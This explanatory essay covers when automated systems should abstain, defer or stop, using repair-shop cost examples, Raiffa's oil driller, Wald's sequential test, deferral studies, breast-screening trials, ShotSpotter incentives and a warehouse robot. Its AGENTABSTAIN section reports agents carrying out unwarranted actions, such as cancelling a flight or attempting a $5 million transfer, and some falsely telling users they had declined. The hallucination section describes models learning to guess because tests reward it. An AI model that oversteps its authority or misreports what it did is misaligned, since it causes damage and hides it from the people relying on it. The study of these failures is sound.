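Such a shop could instead run a small experiment, trying repairs on 20 machines chosen at random from its 500 hardest, at an average loss of $4,000. If the system is still right 10% of the time, about two repairs should succeed. Six or more successes would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so they would be a good reason to test more of those machines and perhaps lower the threshold.

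## What to do with the cases set aside

A threshold determines which cases a system sets aside, but the value of setting them aside depends on the fallback. So far the repair shop has mostly left these machines broken, which earns nothing. Suppose it has four other options:

- A trial fit costs $50 in labour. If the machine still doesn't run, the technician takes the part out undamaged.
- Waiting a day for the manufacturer's bulletin costs $100, as before, and shows whether the system's guess is right.
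- An outside expert charges $150 and names the right part 60% of the time.
- A full inspection costs $500 and always finds the faulty part.

The table gives the average gain per machine, including the price of any part used.

| Option | 80% machines | 40% machines | 10% machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace at once | $500 | $100 | −$200 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Trial fit | **$510** | **$230** | $20 |
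| Wait for the bulletin | $460 | $180 | −$30 |
| Ask the expert | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Inspect | $200 | $200 | **$200** |

The best choice differs between groups because the trial fit and the bulletin only check the system's guess. On the hardest machines that guess is nearly always wrong, so the shop needs a new answer, which only the expert or the inspection can supply. A $500 inspection that only checked the guess would lose $430 on each of these machines.

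The trial fit is a small step, and its value depends on how reliably it can be undone. If one wrong part in ten broke during removal, trial fits on the hardest machines would lose $7 each instead of earning $20.

### Who should get the inspections

Now suppose the shop can only replace a part at once, inspect the machine, or do nothing. An inspected machine earns $1,000 − $300 − $500, or $200. This is the fallback value *F*, so the threshold rises from 0.30 to (300 + 200) ÷ 1,000, or 0.50. The shop earns $100,000 by replacing parts at once in the 200 easiest machines and $160,000 by inspecting the other 800. Its net gain is $260,000, twice what it earned by leaving the rejected machines broken.

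This assumes that each machine gets only one replacement. If the shop could still inspect a machine after a failed attempt, the loss from a wrong guess would be smaller and the threshold would be 0.375.

If the inspector has time for only 100 machines, all of them should come from the 10% group. Inspecting one of those adds $200, because the shop would otherwise leave it alone. Inspecting a machine from the 40% group adds only $100, because the shop could have earned $100 by acting on the guess. Starting with the cases closest to the threshold would therefore add only half as much value.

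The inspection also has to be accurate. If it identified the right part only 80% of the time, an inspected machine would earn nothing on average.

### The oil driller

The classic calculation of what information is worth comes from Howard Raiffa, who published it in 1968. A driller can drill a site, walk away, or first pay $10,000 for seismic soundings. Drilling costs $70,000. A gusher returns $270,000, a trickle $120,000 and a dry hole nothing. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, gives the chance of each combination of oil and underground structure:

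| | Dry hole | Trickle | Gusher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | **0.41** |
| Open structure | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | **0.35** |
| Closed structure | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | **0.24** |
| **Total** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0.20** | **1.00** |

The solution works backward from the drilling decision:

1. Without soundings, drilling returns 0.30 × $120,000 + 0.20 × $270,000, or $90,000 on average. After the cost of drilling, that leaves $20,000.
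2. If the soundings show no structure, the chance of a dry hole is 0.30 ÷ 0.41, or 73%. Drilling would lose about $30,500 on average, so the driller should walk away.
3. With an open structure drilling gains about $32,900, and with a closed one it gains $87,500, so the driller should drill in both cases.
4. Weighting the three results by their chances gives $32,500. Subtracting the fee leaves $22,500.

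The driller should therefore buy the soundings, which are worth $12,500, or $2,500 more than their price. All of that value comes from the "no structure" result, because only that result changes the decision. If the soundings also caused a delay that cost more than $2,500, drilling straight away would be better.

In Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study*, a teaching version of the problem, no test can be worth more than $35,000, because a perfect test would save the $70,000 cost of drilling on the half of sites that are dry. The driller can reject any test that costs more, however accurate it is. Real soundings are far from perfect. In *Hybrid Influence Diagrams Using Mixtures of Truncated Exponentials* (2012), 10% of dry sites show a closed structure, the most promising sign.

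These figures suit a driller who can afford many dry holes. The Harvard driller has only $100,000 and would give up $60,000 to avoid a 50% chance of losing all of it. If straight lines connect his stated preferences on a graph, drilling without a test is clearly worse for him than walking away, and testing first is slightly worse. The AAPG Wiki, a reference site for petroleum geologists, notes that companies short of capital likewise often choose an option with a lower expected value because the better one would tie up too much money.

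### When to stop measuring

The driller can buy only one test. When measurements are cheap and repeatable, the shop also needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, for choosing between two explanations. After each measurement, the user calculates how likely all the results so far would be under the first explanation, and divides that by how likely they would be under the second. The user accepts the first explanation if this ratio reaches *A*, accepts the second if it falls to *B*, and otherwise measures again. The limits are approximately

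*A* = (1 − *β*) ÷ *α* and *B* = *β* ÷ (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the acceptable chance of choosing the first explanation when the second is true, and *β* is the chance of the opposite mistake. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer measurements on average.

Suppose a machine has either a worn bearing or a bent shaft, and a vibration reading points to the true fault 80% of the time. Each reading that points to the bearing multiplies the ratio by four, and each that points to the shaft divides it by four. If both target error rates are 5%, *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19, so the technician stops when one fault is three readings ahead. This takes about five readings on average and gives the wrong answer 1.5% of the time. A technician who always took the same number of readings and went with the majority would need 11 to match that accuracy.

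The calculation assumes the readings are independent. If a loose sensor distorts them all in the same way, repeating the measurement makes the technician more confident without making the diagnosis more accurate.

Wald's basic test has no limit on measurements, so it doesn't need a way to give up. A technician with time for only five readings would still be undecided about 23% of the time, and would need some other way to handle those machines. Liu and colleagues' method for repeatedly sampling a language model does limit the number of samples, and it refuses to answer when the remaining samples look too few to separate the two leading answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question but refused to answer 18.8% of the questions. Those runs used a practical setting that the method's proven guarantees don't cover.

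### Handing cases to people

Ordinary abstention depends only on how confident the system is. In a method called learning to defer, the decision also depends on how well the person who takes over is likely to do. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) explains that research on deferral usually models the human expert's performance explicitly.

The expert's accuracy can change which cases the expert should see. Suppose the 500 hardest machines are half mechanical and half electronic, and the outside expert is right on 90% of the mechanical ones and 30% of the electronic ones. The system's confidence is 10% for both. Asking about a mechanical machine earns $450 on average, and asking about an electronic one loses $150. A shop that asks about all 500 earns $75,000, while one that asks only about the mechanical machines earns $112,500. To learn this rule, the shop needs records of the expert's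 answers as well as the system's. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists further methods, including choosing among several experts and training a model to complement their skills.

Experts also have limited time. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that checks wildlife photographs for animals and defers to a person when its score falls between two limits. They chose the limits that gave the highest accuracy without deferring more than a set share of the images, and settled on a share of about 1%. They estimated that people would then review about 1,000 images a month instead of more than 100,000, reducing the work from 302 hours to about 3. The system was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and only 57.7% of those it deferred.

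Setting aside even slightly more cases than a person can review can create a backlog that makes the reviews too late to be useful. If 25 machines a day go to a technician who can check 20, after 20 days 100 machines will be waiting and a new arrival will wait five days. At $100 a day, that delay costs as much as a full inspection. The threshold for setting cases aside therefore has to reflect how many people can handle, and the same applies to robots that ask an operator for help.

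Too many requests can also make people careless. Hospital staff use the term "alarm fatigue" for the tendency to ignore or silence alarms after too many needless ones. If the shop's expert began approving the system's guesses without looking, the shop would lose $350 on each request about one of the hardest machines, counting the fee and the part.

### How people judge deferred cases

Estimates of how well a system and a person will perform together often assume that people judge deferred cases as they would any others. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each judged 80 photographs that the system had deferred, half of which it had classified wrongly. For each photograph, they saw the system's prediction, a note that it had deferred, both, or neither.

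Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% of the time with only the note, perhaps because the note led them to expect a difficult image and look harder. Showing the prediction made them less accurate on average. When the system was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The system tended to be wrong on images that participants also found difficult, which made its mistakes harder for them to notice.

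Even the best result was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas individual volunteers had been about 96% accurate on the wider collection. The comparison is rough because both the people and the mix of images differed, but a shop that measures its expert's accuracy on ordinary repairs will probably overestimate the expert's accuracy on deferred ones.

Later evidence is less favourable to announcing a deferral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the system could give a prediction for one condition while deferring on another. On the conditions where the system's predictions were mostly wrong, the clinicians did as follows:

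| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers and says so | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

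Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Selecting them by a real confidence score would usually be less accurate. Their clinicians also saw some predictions with others missing, while each photograph in the other study raised only one question. A repair system that reports on several parts is closer to the clinicians' case, and a technician may still read an abstention as "no fault" even if the system records it explicitly.

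### Routing by risk in breast screening

A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden tested a different way to use scarce experts. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

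Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI. This difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard that AI-supported screening be no more than 20% worse. In an earlier analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings with AI. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

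The Swedish system scores every mammogram without abstaining, and at least one radiologist reads each one. A second radiologist reads those with the highest risk, which may not be the ones the system is least sure about. For example, two radiologists read an obvious tumour that an abstaining system could treat as an easy case. The radiologists also saw the scores, along with marks on suspicious areas in mammograms scored 8 or above, so the trial can't separate the effect of the routing from that of this help. Lång and colleagues limited the marks to those scores partly because too many could disturb the readers.

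A German study of 461,818 women came closer to abstention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labelled 57% of examinations "normal", flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists still read every examination, but if they judged a flagged one to be clear, the system showed an alert prompting them to look again. It showed 2,233 alerts, in fewer than 1% of examinations. Radiologists accepted about half of them, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a high yield for an alert.

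Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the AI system, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, but screening would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations.

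### Stopping partway

A system can also start a task and abandon it when success begins to look unlikely. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, apply this to language models that reason at length before answering. Wrong answers tend to involve longer reasoning, so a model can use the most computation on the questions it gets wrong. Their method estimates, after each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. It stops when

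chance of a right answer, given the reasoning so far < value of abstaining

A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The estimate comes from a small network that takes the model's internal numbers as input. To train it, Davidov and colleagues collected complete answers and labelled every point in each one by whether the final answer was right.

If the estimates were perfect, this rule would do at least as well on average as always finishing or deciding only at the start. It could do worse than a single later check, because it may stop reasoning that looks unpromising early but would have recovered.

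In tests on competition mathematics, the small model Phi-3 answered 16% of questions correctly. When the new method abandoned 90% of the questions, Phi-3 got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% under the best method that decided at the start or at one fixed point. For a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math, the figures were 91% and 75%. Deciding at the start saved more computation because the model never began the abandoned questions. The new method kept 92–95% of that saving at 90% abstention, but only 63–86% at 10%.

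Physical work often has natural stopping points too. Suppose a replacement costs $100 to open the machine and $200 to fit the part, and a successful one is worth $1,000. If the chance of success is 40%, a shop that commits to the whole job earns an average of $100 per machine. But suppose opening the machines shows that half have a 70% chance and the other half a 10% chance. A shop that stops work on the second half earns an average of $150 across all the machines. Once a machine is open, the $100 is already spent, so the technician should continue whenever the chance of success is above $200 ÷ $1,000, or 0.20.

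Starting work on a machine can also reduce the value of the fallback. The dealer who paid $150 for each unopened machine won't take one that the shop has opened, so stopping is worth $150 until the shop opens the machine and nothing afterwards. Davidov and colleagues assume that the value of abstaining stays the same throughout, and suggest letting it vary as a next step.

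## Why systems guess when they could hold back

A system can have a good confidence score and a useful fallback and still guess on every case. One reason is the scoring rule that its developers use in training and testing. Many rules give at least as many points for guessing as for abstaining, so a system learns to guess when it is trained to maximise its points.

### How a scoring rule sets a threshold

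Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a blank. If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing never lowers the expected score. The best strategy is to answer every question, just as a repair shop would do best to try every likely fix if parts and labour were free.

A test can make abstaining worthwhile by charging for wrong answers. Suppose the examiner wants answers only when confidence exceeds *t*, and sets the charge at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

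*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.50 requires a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.90 requires 9. The repair shop's threshold of 0.30 requires 0.43, as before.

Here are the total scores of three policies on the shop's 1,000 machines:

| Policy | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 0.43 | Score if errors cost 1 | Net gain |
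|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all 1,000 | **330** | 43 | −340 | $30,000 |
| Act on the best 500 | 280 | **186** | 60 | **$130,000** |
| Act on the best 200 | 160 | 143 | **120** | $100,000 |

When the scoring has no penalty for errors, the forced-answer system gets the highest score but earns the shop the least money. A manager who compared systems by accuracy alone would buy it. With a penalty of 0.43 points per error, the scores are proportional to the shop's profits, at $700 a point. A penalty of 1 point is too high for this shop and favours a policy that gives up $30,000.

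### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is how language models come to state falsehoods with confidence. In one example, they asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation has two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues relate this to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, under conditions that pretraining tends to meet. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least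 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would be very bad at imitating text.

In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when uncertain and one that guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on any test that gives no credit for a blank, so developers who tune models for such tests will tend to produce ones that guess.

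Separate tests for hallucination exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few of these can outweigh the many main tests that reward guessing, so they want to change how the main tests are scored. The later *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proposes "open rubric" evaluations, which give the model the scoring rules, including the penalty for an error.

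*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees, and lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. It also points out that developers often use a second language model to grade answers. These graders tend to give long answers higher scores and can mark fluent falsehoods as correct, a problem that a penalty for errors would not solve. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the more limited claim that the tests encourage models to guess but do not directly cause hallucinations.

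In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai's co-author Vempala describes their work as entirely theoretical. The training runs by Zhang and colleagues described earlier give it some experimental support, since models answered almost everything when an abstention scored the same as an error. But those models were small, and commercial developers combine many kinds of reward, so these results don't show how much of a commercial model's guessing comes from the way tests score its answers.

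Accuracy is still a reasonable measure for some uses. A programmer who runs every suggested fix through an automatic check loses little when one fails, and may prefer a model that always tries. But ranking models by accuracy would mislead someone choosing one to order spare parts, where a wrong order wastes resources.

### A reward of +1, 0 and −1

Vempala suggests scoring right answers +1, expressions of uncertainty 0 and errors below zero. TruthRL, the training method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, scores errors −1. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so it scores better than expressing uncertainty only when *p* is above 0.5. That threshold is too high for the repair shop and would be too low in the earlier case where a wrong part did $2,000 of damage.

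In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise this fixed threshold because it ignores how difficult each question is. In their method, the model gives eight responses to every training question. The new reward for abstaining is 1 − 2*q*, where *q* is the share of attempted answers that are right. If one attempt in six is right, an abstention earns about +0.67, and if five in six are right, it earns about −0.67.

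Using that reward directly gave too little credit to the rare right answers to hard questions. The training algorithm scores each response relative to the average reward for its question, and a large reward for abstaining raised that average. Pan and colleagues therefore scored the responses with the old rewards first, then added 1 − 2*q* to the score of each abstention.

The new reward does not move the threshold. Abstaining now beats answering when 1 − 2*q* is greater than 2*q* − 1, which is still when *q* is below 0.5. The reward gives a stronger incentive on very easy and very difficult questions, but a model trained with it should still abstain at 40%, where the repair shop would want it to act. The criticism also seems misdirected, because if every error costs the same, one threshold is right for both easy and hard questions. The problem with 0.5 is that nobody calculated it from the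 costs.

Pan and colleagues also describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) that does move the threshold. The user chooses *t*, and an abstention earns 2*t* − 1, so answering is better when *p* is above *t*. The repair shop would set the reward for abstaining at −0.4. Pan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their own method doesn't require users to choose *t*, but without *t*, nothing in the training reflects how bad an error is.

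Even a correctly calculated reward may not produce the intended behaviour. By this formula, a reward of −0.9 sets the threshold at 0.05, so the models in Zhang and colleagues' runs should have answered nearly everything, but that reward cut coverage sharply. A developer who trains a model this way still has to measure how often it abstains.

Pan and colleagues tested their method on *AbstentionBench*, whose 20 datasets cover questions with no known answer, false premises, unclear intentions, missing context, outdated information and matters of opinion. The main score combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that were justified. The results are weak evidence that the new reward is better. The new method beat TruthRL on just 17 of 31 subsets, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once. A language model graded the answers,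 and in an earlier check its grades had matched human judgments only 82.3% of the time.

On questions with no known answer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new method abstained more accurately than three much larger commercial models. The smaller model had the advantage of specific training, but the result suggests that a model does not have to be large to learn when to abstain. Pan and colleagues also note that *AbstentionBench* found no direct relationship between a model's accuracy and how well it abstains.

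### The same incentive in a police contract

New York City's police department pays for ShotSpotter, a system that uses more than 2,000 acoustic sensors to detect gunfire. When the software detects a possible gunshot, an employee of the supplier reviews the recording and either dismisses it or alerts the police, who send officers to the location. Dismissing a sound is a "no" rather than an abstention, but it has the same effect on officers' time.

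The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* explains how the contract measures the supplier's performance:

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

If the supplier misses the 90% target in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, the city receives a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. The formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so a false alert can only raise the score. Dismissing a sound that turns out to be a shooting can lower it.

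In Manhattan in February 2022, for example, the supplier sent 105 alerts and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Sending another 165 alerts would have raised the score to 90%, even if all were about cars backfiring. The audit does not show that anyone did this. Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds the sensors pick up, but the contract gives them no financial reason to dismiss a doubtful one.

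In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts:

| Result | Alerts | Average time on each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | | |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 32 minutes | 411.2 |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 20 minutes | 15.7 |

The 818 alerts that were not confirmed shootings took 426.9 hours, or twice that if two officers went to each. In the eight months the auditors examined, the share of alerts that were confirmed shootings ranged from 8% to 20%.

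An "unconfirmed" alert is one for which officers found no casings, video, witnesses or other evidence of a shooting, but it may still have been for real gunfire. In Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*, Tom Chittum, an executive at the supplier, argues that the people who fired may have fled or picked up their casings, and that witnesses often leave. The police add that later investigation may confirm some of these shootings, but they don't keep the records needed to count them. We can conclude from the June figures only that between 13% and 95% of the alerts were for real gunfire. Brad Lander, then New York City Comptroller, went beyond this evidence in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) when he described nearly 87% of alerts as false positives.

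A low confirmation rate also doesn't prove that the police respond to too many alerts. In June they spent 3.5 hours on other alerts for each confirmed shooting, and many people would accept that to reach a gunshot victim sooner. It is harder to judge how much the alerts add to emergency calls. Nobody called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, and the police spent about 13 hours on other alerts for each of those 33. Officers also arrived an average of 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a call about outdoor gunfire. The police think the real difference is larger, because people hesitate before they call. They also argue, in a reply quoted in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024), that officers' presence discourages crime, though they concede that this is difficult to measure.

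Lander suggested reducing the supplier's fee if, for example, more than half of its alerts did not lead to a confirmed shooting. Like the reward of +1, 0 and −1, this sets the cut-off at one half regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. To meet it in June 2023, the supplier could have sent at most 244 alerts, even if it had kept all 122 that the police confirmed. In practice it would probably have dismissed some real shootings. A charge for each unfounded alert, set near the value of the officers' time, would give reviewers a reason to dismiss doubtful sounds without imposing a quota. The charge would still not apply to false alerts that the police record as unconfirmed.

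In February 2025, Lander declined to register a renewal of the contract. His reasons were procedural, including an optional fourth year that the original terms did not allow. His office said the audit did not influence the decision, but repeated the criticism that the contract has no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, replied that its contracts with the city include financial penalties for poor performance. Both statements can be true, because the penalty described in the audit is for missing the 90% target, and false alerts make that target easier to reach.

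Later that month, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. In the announcement, the company kept the 90% target and did not mention any charge for false alerts. SoundThinking (2026) confirmed in its financial results that the renewal went through in early 2025. The term runs until December 2027. The company gives its average monthly accuracy in New York for 2024 as 94%. If it used the contract's formula, that figure does not measure the share of alerts that were for real gunfire.

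### Agents that act when they should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software agents hold back when they should. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. An agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the second task, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

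The reasons to stop fall into eight groups. Five are visible from the start, such as missing details or conflicting instructions, and the other three appear only once the agent begins work, such as a tool that fails. To pass, an agent must refuse or ask for clarification, and it must not make any change the task called for. The benchmark checks the record of the agent's actions for such changes, and a language model judges the agent's final message.

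The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that chose at random would score at most 25%. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses, so the measure avoids the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B
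- **Anthropic:** Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7
- **Google:** Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- **Other developers:** MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

All of these were available by May 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since then.

| | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
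| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models were practically tied, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more of the tasks it should have completed, while Opus 4.7 was better at stopping and was the only model that abstained more reliably than it acted. Users whose errors would waste a lot of resources would have good reason to choose Opus 4.7, although its paired accuracy was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

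Being good at tasks did not make models good at abstaining. In pairs where a model had completed the first task, the median model still failed to abstain on 41% of the second tasks. Newer Claude models abstained correctly more often than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* had a similar result for questions; in Liu and colleagues' summary, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem.

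Under the cost rule, the threshold for acting should be higher when a wrong action does damage, but the models showed little sign of applying a higher one. About half of the pairs involved a request to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest involved only a request for information. When the models should have abstained, they did so on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. They refused in words at almost the same rate for both, 63% and 62%.

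In 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained, agents took no harmful action but did not explain that they were declining. This wastes few resources, but the user may not realise that the work is unfinished. In 19.7% they went ahead with the action. In another 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then told the user that they had declined, so a user who believed them would have no reason to look for the damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the runs where it should have abstained from changing something, and GPT-5.2 in about 9%.

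Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent carrying on after a tool had already returned that reason. Three models tried to transfer $5 million without proper grounds, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

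These results have limits. Each model attempted each task only once, and GPT-5.4 was both a tested model and the judge. Half of the tasks contained a reason to stop, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. The environments were simulated software, whereas RoboAbstention, a separate benchmark, concerns robots. The results fit the idea that models learn to guess when developers reward only completed tasks, but comparing trained models cannot show which part of their training caused the guessing.

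Developers can prevent some of these failures without waiting for better training. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, as cited by Liu and colleagues, propose a checkpoint outside the model that blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, a necessary check is missing or the agent lacks authority. In the flight example, such a checkpoint could block the cancellation until the agent had found a replacement seat. The traveller would keep the original booking even if the model tended to guess.

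## Robots that stop, ask or put the item back

Amazon's warehouses store goods in fabric shelving units divided into small bins, and workers place items in these bins more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes a robot that does the same work. The items vary widely, many bins are nearly full, and elastic bands across the front hold the contents in. The robot can skip an unpromising attempt, or abandon one partway and put the item back.

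### Choosing what to attempt

The robot has up to 32 items waiting on a rack and up to 52 bins to choose from. Software uses camera images to estimate how much room each bin has, or would have if the robot pushed its contents aside. It then lists the feasible combinations of item, bin and movement. The simplest movements place an item in space that is already free. In a "sweep", the robot first slides a thin metal plank into the bin and presses the contents to one side. If nothing on the rack fits, another shelving unit replaces the current one in about six seconds.

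To compare combinations, the planner can calculate how each would change the number of items stowed per hour:

expected rate = *p* × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*T* + *t*₁) + (1 − *p*) × *N* ÷ (*T* + *t*₀)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *N* is the number of items stowed so far and *T* is the time spent so far. A successful attempt takes *t*₁ and a failed one takes *t*₀. Suppose the robot has stowed 100 items in 1,600 seconds, or 225 an hour. An attempt to use free space, with a 90% chance of success and taking 11 seconds if it works or 15 if it fails, would raise the expected rate to 225.4. A sweep with a 67% chance, taking 14 seconds if it works or 19 if it fails, would lower it to 224.3. So the robot should fill the free space before it starts sweeping.

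The main results come from a simpler planner, which ranked movements by how often each type had succeeded and required some spare room around the item. A newer version estimates *p* for each combination, using decision trees trained on past attempts. In a randomised test on 922 shelving units, the newer version stowed 326 items an hour and the simpler one 308.

The robot deliberately makes riskier choices up to 5% of the time to collect training data, either by accepting a tighter fit or by picking a movement at random. This is a practical way to address the problem of selective labels, because a robot that always left a wide margin would produce no data on whether a narrower one works. These experiments also waste much less than a repair shop's, since many failed attempts use up only time.

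### Checking before letting go

The robot holds each item between two small conveyor belts. After a sweep, it measures the space it has made and compares this with the item's width. If the space is too small, the robot stops the attempt and the item goes back to the rack. Otherwise the belts feed the item into the bin while the gripper closes behind it. If the belts stall or the gripper stays as wide as the item, the item has not gone in, and the belts run backward to retrieve it. Hudson and colleagues call an attempt that ends with the item still in the gripper an unproductive cycle.

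Human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85,859 (85.9%) | 72,390 (90.7%) | 13,469 (66.7%) |
| Unproductive cycle | 9,311 (9.3%) | 4,530 (5.7%) | 4,780 (23.7%) |
| Any defect | 4,830 (4.8%) | 2,875 (3.6%) | 1,955 (9.7%) |
| – Item dropped | 3,767 (3.8%) | | |
| – Item damaged | 244 (0.2%) | | |
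| – Other | 819 (0.8%) | | |

"Other" includes items left hanging out of a bin and bands that did not close properly. If we count an unproductive cycle as an abstention, the robot had 90.7% coverage and 94.7% precision. About two thirds of the 14,141 unsuccessful attempts ended with the item safely in the gripper. Some of those might have succeeded if the robot had kept pushing, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

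An unproductive cycle takes 18 to 20 seconds, slightly longer than the average successful stow, and the robot can try the same item again in another bin. Even a failed sweep provides useful measurements of free space. Estimates based only on images were 36 mm too low on average, while those that used measurements from an earlier sweep had almost no average error, although individual estimates still varied nearly as much.

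A person has to deal with a dropped item, and the fall may break it. Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Folded book pages and crushed lightweight boxes were also common. Across 14 billion items a year, a damage rate of 0.24% would mean about 34 million damaged items. Hudson and colleagues say that damage above a very low level would make the system commercially unviable. They expect about 3% of cycles to be unproductive even in a mature system.

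The planner's formula doesn't reflect this difference because it scores every failure only by the time it takes. When the robot places items in free space, a defect takes 10.2 seconds on average and an unproductive cycle takes 18.2. A planner that followed the formula alone would therefore favor dropping an item over putting it back. The formula needs a separate penalty for defects, like the *D* in the repair shop's threshold.

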